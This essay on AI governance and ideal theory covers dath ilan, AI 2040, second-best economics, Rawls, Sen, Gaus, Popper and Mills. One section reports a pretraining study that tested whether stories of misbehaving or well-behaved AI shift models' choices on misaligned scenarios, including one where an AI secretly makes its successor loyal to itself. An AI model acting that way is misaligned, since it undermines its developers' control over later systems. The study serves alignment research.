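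Role play could test a recommended scenario more directly. The AI Futures Project could give Plan A's deal to groups of strangers, reward the Chinese team for cheating successfully and record how often the deal lasts until 2040. A useful estimate would require many games. If the deal survived in ten out of twenty, the true rate for such players could still plausibly be between 30% and 70%. But even a few games might reveal a way of cheating that Plan A doesn't address.

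### Stories as training text for AI

Stories about AI may now affect how AI systems behave. A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing (pretraining), and its developers then train it to be helpful and safe (post-training). The pretraining text includes novels, film plot summaries and articles on how AI might betray us, so a model told to act as an AI assistant might imitate the treacherous machines they describe.

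Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by comparing four fairly small models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). One learned from ordinary web text. Another learned from web text that the researchers had filtered with a list of terms to remove most discussion of AI. The other two learned from ordinary text plus about 1% of extra documents. One model's extra documents showed AI systems behaving badly, and the other's showed them behaving well. Other AI models wrote these documents, nearly 15 million in all, as research papers, news articles, science fiction and other kinds of text. Each document explained why the AI had rejected the alternative behavior.

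The researchers then gave the models 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions, one aligned and one misaligned but tempting. They took one scenario from *AI 2027*, in which Agent-4 secretly makes its successor loyal to itself. The model had to choose between doing the same and giving its successor the developers' goals. Some scenarios came from articles like *AI 2027*, and the extra documents described similar situations. Others came from textbooks and had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

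| Training text | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to situations the documents hadn't covered. The bad examples had a much smaller effect, and none on the textbook questions. A model that picked at random would choose the misaligned action half the time, so scores of 45% and 51% may reflect confusion as much as misalignment.

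Much of the benefit survived post-training. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model with the extra bad examples also did better than the ordinary one after post-training. The researchers suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train away if the model has seen a lot of it.

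The method looks practical. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of pretraining gave most of the benefit, and the models lost at most four percentage points on average across seven tests of ability. Adding good examples also worked better than removing discussion of dangerous AI, so people who write about it needn't stop for fear of teaching AI to behave badly. But the models only answered questions. An AI that chooses the right action from a list might still do something else when it has a real task and access to a computer, and much larger models might respond differently.

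These documents depict well-behaved AI rather than well-governed societies, and a story can depict one without the other. The Minds are usually good examples of the AI behavior the researchers used. In AI 2040, by contrast, well-behaved governments keep their AI researchers under guard, and a model might learn from this that an AI in its position is probably a suspect.

The amount of text matters too. All the stories in the Future of Life Institute's contest came to at most 288,000 words, or roughly 400,000 tokens (words or parts of words), while the model with the good examples had about 5.5 billion tokens of extra text. To match that, a developer would need about 14,000 times as much text as the contest produced, presumably written by other AI models. Testing whether stories of good government improve a model's behaviour would require training another model on them, and each of these small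 models took about 20,000 hours on a high-end AI chip.

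## Whether an ideal society can guide an imperfect one

A reader who finds dath ilan convincing might want her own government to copy one of its policies, such as keeping dangerous AI research secret, even though her government has nobody like the Keepers. Economists and philosophers have long argued about whether adopting part of an ideal helps when the rest can't be achieved.

### The theory of the second best

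A Paretian optimum is a state of the economy in which nobody can become better off without somebody else becoming worse off. An economy reaches it only by meeting several conditions at once, for example that the price of each good equals the cost of making one more unit. *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956), by the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster, shows that if something stops the economy from meeting one condition, meeting the others is in general no longer the best policy. Its corollary, quoted in full in Anti-Dismal's *The second best* (2011), is that a situation that meets more of the conditions isn't necessarily, or even probably, better than one that meets fewer. Lipsey and Lancaster noticed that people in separate fields kept rediscovering the main result and being surprised by it.

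Lipsey's *Generality Versus Context Specificity* gives an example with three goods, X, Y and Z, which buyers value equally. Ideally none of them would be taxed, but suppose the government can't remove a 10% tax on Y. The best tax on Z is then 4.8% instead of zero. With no tax on Z, people buy the right amount of it compared with X but too much compared with Y. A 10% tax on Z would correct the second proportion but upset the first, so the best rate is about halfway. Abolishing a 5% tax on Z because ideal markets have no taxes would make people worse off, as would abolishing any other tax on Z below 9.8%.

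Lipsey says the theory applies to maximising anything, so it should cover safety from AI. Suppose a few officials in Orvane, the invented country with ten AI companies, act as guardians of dangerous research. Keeping the research secret stops careless outsiders from using it, but also stops anyone from catching guardians who misuse it. The table gives invented scores out of 100 for how well things turn out.

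| | Trustworthy guardians | Untrustworthy guardians |
|---|---|---|
| Secret research | 100 | 20 |
| Published research | 70 | 50 |

The ideal country combines secrecy with trustworthy guardians. Orvane has neither, and scores 50. If it copies only the secrecy, its score falls to 20, even though it is now more like the ideal. If it finds trustworthy guardians first, its score rises to 70, and adding secrecy then raises it to 100.

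Orvane's citizens don't know whether their guardians are trustworthy. If the chance that they are is *q*, secrecy is worth 20 + 80*q* on average and publication 50 + 20*q*, so secrecy is better only if *q* is above 50%. Keltham, who put the chance that dath ilan's government was secretly corrupt at about 2%, could reasonably choose secrecy on these figures. A citizen of Orvane who puts *q* at 40% should choose publication, which is then worth 58 on average, compared with 52 for secrecy.

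Copying goes wrong here because the two features interact. If secrecy added 20 points whoever was in charge, Orvane could adopt it without worrying about the guardians.

A government often can't tell how its institutions interact, and the economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued that in that case it should follow the ideal rule. His argument assumes that each step away from the best policy does more harm than the step before. Suppose the harm is the square of the distance, and a government is three steps from the best policy but doesn't know in which direction. A step the right way cuts the harm from 9 to 4, a gain of 5, while a step the wrong way raises it from 9 to 16, a loss of 7. Guessing does harm on average, so the government should stay where it is. Ng imagined a government that was already following the ideal rule, but Lipsey replies that the argument works just as well from any other starting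 point, so it favours whatever policy a country already has. The argument doesn't support even the existing policy when that policy is so bad that another step in the wrong direction would make little difference.

Lipsey still thinks economists can give good advice on narrower questions, such as where to build a bridge to reduce traffic jams. Similarly, engineers who don't know what a perfect society looks like could tell a government which monitoring equipment would detect a hidden AI project at the lowest cost.

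### Do we need to know the ideal?

The political philosopher John Rawls thought that an ideal society can guide an imperfect one. *A Theory of Justice* (1971) separates ideal theory, which works out principles for a society where practically everyone follows them and conditions are favourable, from nonideal theory, which deals with injustice, poverty and people who break the rules. Rawls put ideal theory first because he thought reformers would otherwise have no aim.

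Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, disagreed in *The Idea of Justice* (2009). In a passage that La Vie des idées quotes, he sees no reason why judging X to be better than Y should require identifying some perfect Z. openDemocracy's *Amartya Sen and Idea of Justice* explains his comparison with mountains. Knowing that Everest is taller than both Kilimanjaro and Mount McKinley doesn't help anyone tell which of those two is taller. By the same reasoning, an official can see that a law requiring companies to report serious AI accidents is better than no law, without reading AI 2040.

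Sen also denies that knowing the ideal is enough to compare flawed societies, as the philosopher Laura Valentini notes in a paper on his argument. Societies fall short in different ways, and the one that most resembles the ideal may not be the best. In Sen's example, a person who likes red wine best may prefer white to a mixture of the two, although the mixture is closer to red.

A. John Simmons defended Rawls in *Ideal and Nonideal Theory* (2010), which describes most of the attention philosophers had paid to Rawls's distinction between the two as superficial or misguided. He answered Sen with the same mountain analogy. If you want to reach the highest peak, knowing which of two lower peaks is taller doesn't settle much, because the taller one may not be on the way. A good policy must be politically possible, morally permissible and likely to work, and Simmons counts it as working only if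 it helps bring about the ideal in the long run.

Suppose America and China can reach only one of two agreements. Crisis hotlines would permanently lower the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points. Joint research on inspections would by itself lower it by only four, but has an even chance of leading to a full deal that lowers it by 30 in total. The research would therefore lower the risk by 17 points on average (0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 30), and someone who looked only at immediate results would mistakenly choose the hotlines.

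This is a good reason to look ahead, but it doesn't show that anyone needs to know the ideal. Sen could include the later deal in his comparison knowing only that it was better than no deal. A reply to him, Crooked Timber's *Amartya Sen’s Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010), argues that harder decisions do need a theory of the ideal, for instance when a fairer society in the long run would require sacrificing one generation for later ones. Even then, people seem to need principles for weighing one generation's losses against another's gains more than a picture of the finished society. Steinhoff's harsher *The Uselessness of Rawls’s “Ideal Theory”* (2015) argues that Simmons and others fail to rescue Rawls's version, but accepts that some other kinds of ideal theory are useful.

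### Gaus on giving up nearer improvements

In *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), the American philosopher Gerald Gaus argued that people who pursue an ideal society must often give up nearer and more certain improvements. He called this dilemma "The Choice". Giving up those improvements requires a fair idea of what the ideal society would be, and Gaus doubted that we have one.

Gaus (2018) illustrates it with a society that has to organise public goods, private goods, incomes and jobs. Markets, officials or voters can decide each of the four, which makes 81 possible societies. At present, officials decide on public goods and markets decide the rest. A socialist gives this society 50 points for justice. Her ideal society would score 100, and in it voters decide everything except private goods, which she leaves to the market. Letting voters decide on public goods would be a step towards this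 ideal, but it might reduce the score to 40 because the rich could spend money to influence the vote. If officials set incomes instead, the score might rise to 60, but she regards rule by experts as a step away from her ideal.

She might accept 40 for a while if she were sure of reaching 100. But nobody has ever lived in her ideal society, and Gaus thinks it almost certain that she would drastically revise her view of it as she got closer. If it is equally likely to be worth 100 or 30, its expected value is 65, only slightly more than the 60 she could have immediately.

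The underlying model comes from the biologist Stuart Kauffman, who used it to study how genes combine. If each institution's effects are independent of the others, every step towards the ideal is an improvement. As more institutions depend on each other, the landscape has more lesser peaks from which any one step leads down, and The Choice becomes practically unavoidable. Exploring with other people helps only partly because, according to the *Introduction to Symposium on Gerald Gaus’ The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2017), people who think alike can imagine few alternatives, while a diverse society can imagine more but disagrees about what to look for.

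Tom Davidson similarly objects to Plan A that if the world builds ten thousand times as many chips under a deal and the deal then collapses, it may be worse off than if it had never started. But governments don't always have to choose between modest and ambitious agreements. Research on inspections would be useful for a modest agreement next year as well as an ambitious one in 2040.

Wiens (2016), in *Assessing ideal theories*, defends the ideal as a target more generally. He argues that the theory of the second best gives no compelling general reason to abandon it, but that anyone who sets such a target must analyse causes and compare alternatives. For an imagined society, this means working out what each stage on the way would be like if the next one never came. *AI 2040* at least tries to do this by planning for the deal's collapse, whereas Banks left the story of the Culture's founding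 untold.

### Blueprints and small trials

Karl Popper feared what people would do to reach an ideal. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he describes a utopian engineer who believes that rational action needs a goal, and so draws up a blueprint of the whole society before changing anything. Popper thought carrying out such a blueprint required "a strong centralized rule of a few", a phrase that *The Politics of Democracy*, a 1951 review, quotes.

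The few rulers carrying out the plan would upset a lot of people and have to ignore or silence many complaints, including those that could show the plan was failing. The work would also take generations. If later rulers preferred a different ideal, everyone's earlier sacrifices would have been for nothing. And a government that changes everything at once can't tell which change caused which result.

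Popper instead recommended piecemeal engineering, in which reformers attack the worst existing evils one at a time, see what happens and correct their mistakes. He thought people would agree more easily about which suffering to end than about what a perfect life is like. Séb Krier's case against comprehensive plans for AI belongs to the same tradition.

But some institutions don't work when only partly adopted. If America opened its data centres to inspectors and China did not, America would probably be worse off than with no inspections at all. Piecemeal reform also relies on trial and error, which is a good method only where people survive the errors. A reformer could usually reverse a mistake like one-sided inspections, but nobody could reverse the release of a hostile superintelligence.

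Erik Olin Wright, an American sociologist, combined the ambition of utopian writers with an interest in small trials. In *Real Utopias as Destination, Process and Strategy*, he admits that "real utopia" is a contradiction, since Thomas More made up "utopia" from Greek words for "good place" and "no place". He recommends studying unusual institutions that already work somewhere, so that people know what to build when they get the chance. One of his best-known examples is Porto Alegre in Brazil, where residents' assemblies began helping to decide the city's spending in 1989. People could learn how the assemblies worked without redesigning the whole country.

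He asked whether an alternative is desirable, viable and achievable, according to a summary of his book on the blog A Higher Stage (2011). A viable institution would keep working as intended once it existed, and an achievable one is one people could create from where they are now. Many readers find the Culture desirable, but Banks does little to show that it is achievable. AI 2040 goes into detail on viability, such as how inspectors would find hidden chips, while Friedman's criticisms are mostly about whether the deal is achievable.

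Small trials can mislead, however. Direct democracy in dath ilan works with fifty voters and fails with ten thousand. If a town let a prediction market choose between two bus routes, nobody would spend a million dollars to manipulate it, but somebody probably would if the market decided who was allowed to train the most powerful AI.

### Mills on what the ideal leaves out

Designing alternatives is only one of the four tasks set out in Wright's lecture slides, *Envisioning Real Utopias* (2012). The others are to settle the moral principles, diagnose what is wrong with existing institutions and work out how to change them. Authors of imagined societies can easily skip the diagnosis, because the faults of the real world don't exist in theirs.

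The philosopher Charles Mills criticized political philosophers' use of ideal theory in *“Ideal Theory” as Ideology* (2005). According to *Social freedom as ideology* (Ng 2025), Mills charged that ideal theory is ideological and serves the interests of privileged groups. For example, a theorist might work out fair rules for an imagined society that has never had racism. The rules would not cover repairing the damage racism does, because nobody there has suffered any. She then puts off dealing with that damage until she applies her theory, and privileged people have little reason to object. Stanley, in *The legacy of Charles Mills*, says that the exclusive focus on ideal justice that Mills opposed treats real injustices as incidental instead of as part of how a society works.

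*Affirmative Action and the General Theory of the Second Best* (Blog of the APA, 2023) uses Lipsey and Lancaster's result to support Mills. If your favourite dessert is a chocolate chip cookie, your second choice is unlikely to be a single chocolate chip and may well be cheesecake. Similarly, universities in a perfectly just society might ignore an applicant's race, but an unjust society doesn't necessarily become fairer when its universities stop helping people it used to exclude.

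Dath ilan is an extreme case of what worried Mills. Its government has hidden the past, so its people couldn't trace anyone's advantages to an old injustice. AI 2040 describes a world closer to ours. America and China settle the main terms of the deal and other countries join afterwards, so a reader of Mills would ask what a poor country could do if it disliked those terms.

But an ideal can also expose injustice, as More's Utopia did in Europe. The Future of Life Institute required its contestants to estimate the life expectancy of the poorest 20% and say which rights Americans had lost, so they had to consider who might do badly in their worlds. Other authors could answer similar questions, and also ask who would lose out during the transition.

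### Why readers dislike described utopias

An ideal won't guide people who find it repellent, even if it is fair and workable. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, asked several hundred people to rate short descriptions of utopias, including some he had written. No description averaged as high as 4 out of 5. In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, he thinks the problem comes mostly from trying to describe a utopia.

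Utopias sound dull because people get much of their satisfaction, and many of their friendships, from dealing with difficulties together. They sound homogeneous because any one way of life appeals to only a small part of the population, and a world where everyone lives that way feels totalitarian. They also sound alien. People value many things about their present lives that they couldn't list, so they feel something is missing from a world that is too different.

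Karnofsky's example is *Walden Two*, B. F. Skinner's 1948 novel about a community whose members work about four hours a day and choose their own jobs. He agrees that each sentence of a summary sounds like an improvement, but he pictures fake smiles and a vague pressure not to complain. Further details, such as communal child-rearing and a taboo on saying thank you, make the impression worse.

The utopia that did best in his survey let people do whatever they wanted as long as they didn't interfere with anyone else. This surprised him, since most respondents were on the political left, and a utopia centred on government did very badly. Readers can imagine keeping whatever they like about their own lives in a world described so loosely, but they can't picture it clearly enough to get excited about it. If the author adds vivid details, it starts to sound dull, homogeneous and alien again.

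People's dislike of an imagined society is weak evidence that it would be bad. Karnofsky suspects that a description of today's world would have horrified most people a thousand years ago, even though life is probably much better now. But dislike is a practical problem for a plan such as AI 2040, which needs voters to support it for a decade. The scenario can't avoid this problem by leaving out the robots and the dividend, because it is meant to show how the economy would work.

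### When to borrow an institution

Borrowing a single institution avoids much of this problem. Someone who would hate to live in dath ilan may still like its festival where people rehearse overthrowing a bad government. But according to the theory of the second best, an institution that works well in an ideal society may not work well in an imperfect one, so a borrower has to find out what else the institution relies on in its original setting.

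Mutual inspection looks promising in this respect. Its designers assumed that each side would try to cheat, and real governments already distrust each other enough for it to work. Secrecy on dath ilan's model relies on trustworthy guardians, and a country that copies it without them gets the lowest score in Orvane's table. A borrowed institution should also be worth having even if nothing else from the imagined world is ever adopted, because Gaus is probably right that the later steps will look different when people reach them.

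A society isn't better just because it resembles the imagined one. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz suggests that the best achievable society may be the one closest to the ideal, but only if we describe societies by features that are valuable in themselves and more of each is always better. Safety and freedom might be such features, but secrecy is not, so anyone copying an imagined society's secrecy should ask how much safety it would bring.

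If nobody knows the answer, a brief trial of a policy may be worthwhile even when adopting it outright would be a mistake. In Orvane, a citizen who puts the chance of trustworthy guardians at 40% expects 58 points from publication and should prefer it to secrecy. But suppose Orvane could try secrecy briefly, learn whether its guardians were trustworthy, and return to publication if they weren't. It would end up with 100 points 40% of the time and 50 points otherwise, an average of 70. That is 12 more than publication alone, so the trial is worth running if it loses Orvane fewer than 12 points.

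This works only if Orvane can really change its mind and the people affected by the trial can see what went wrong. Secrecy undermines both conditions, because untrustworthy guardians could hide the evidence against them and refuse to give up their powers when the trial ended. Two countries that wanted to try mutual inspection could start with one data centre each. Each could hide a few chips to test whether the other's inspectors could find them.
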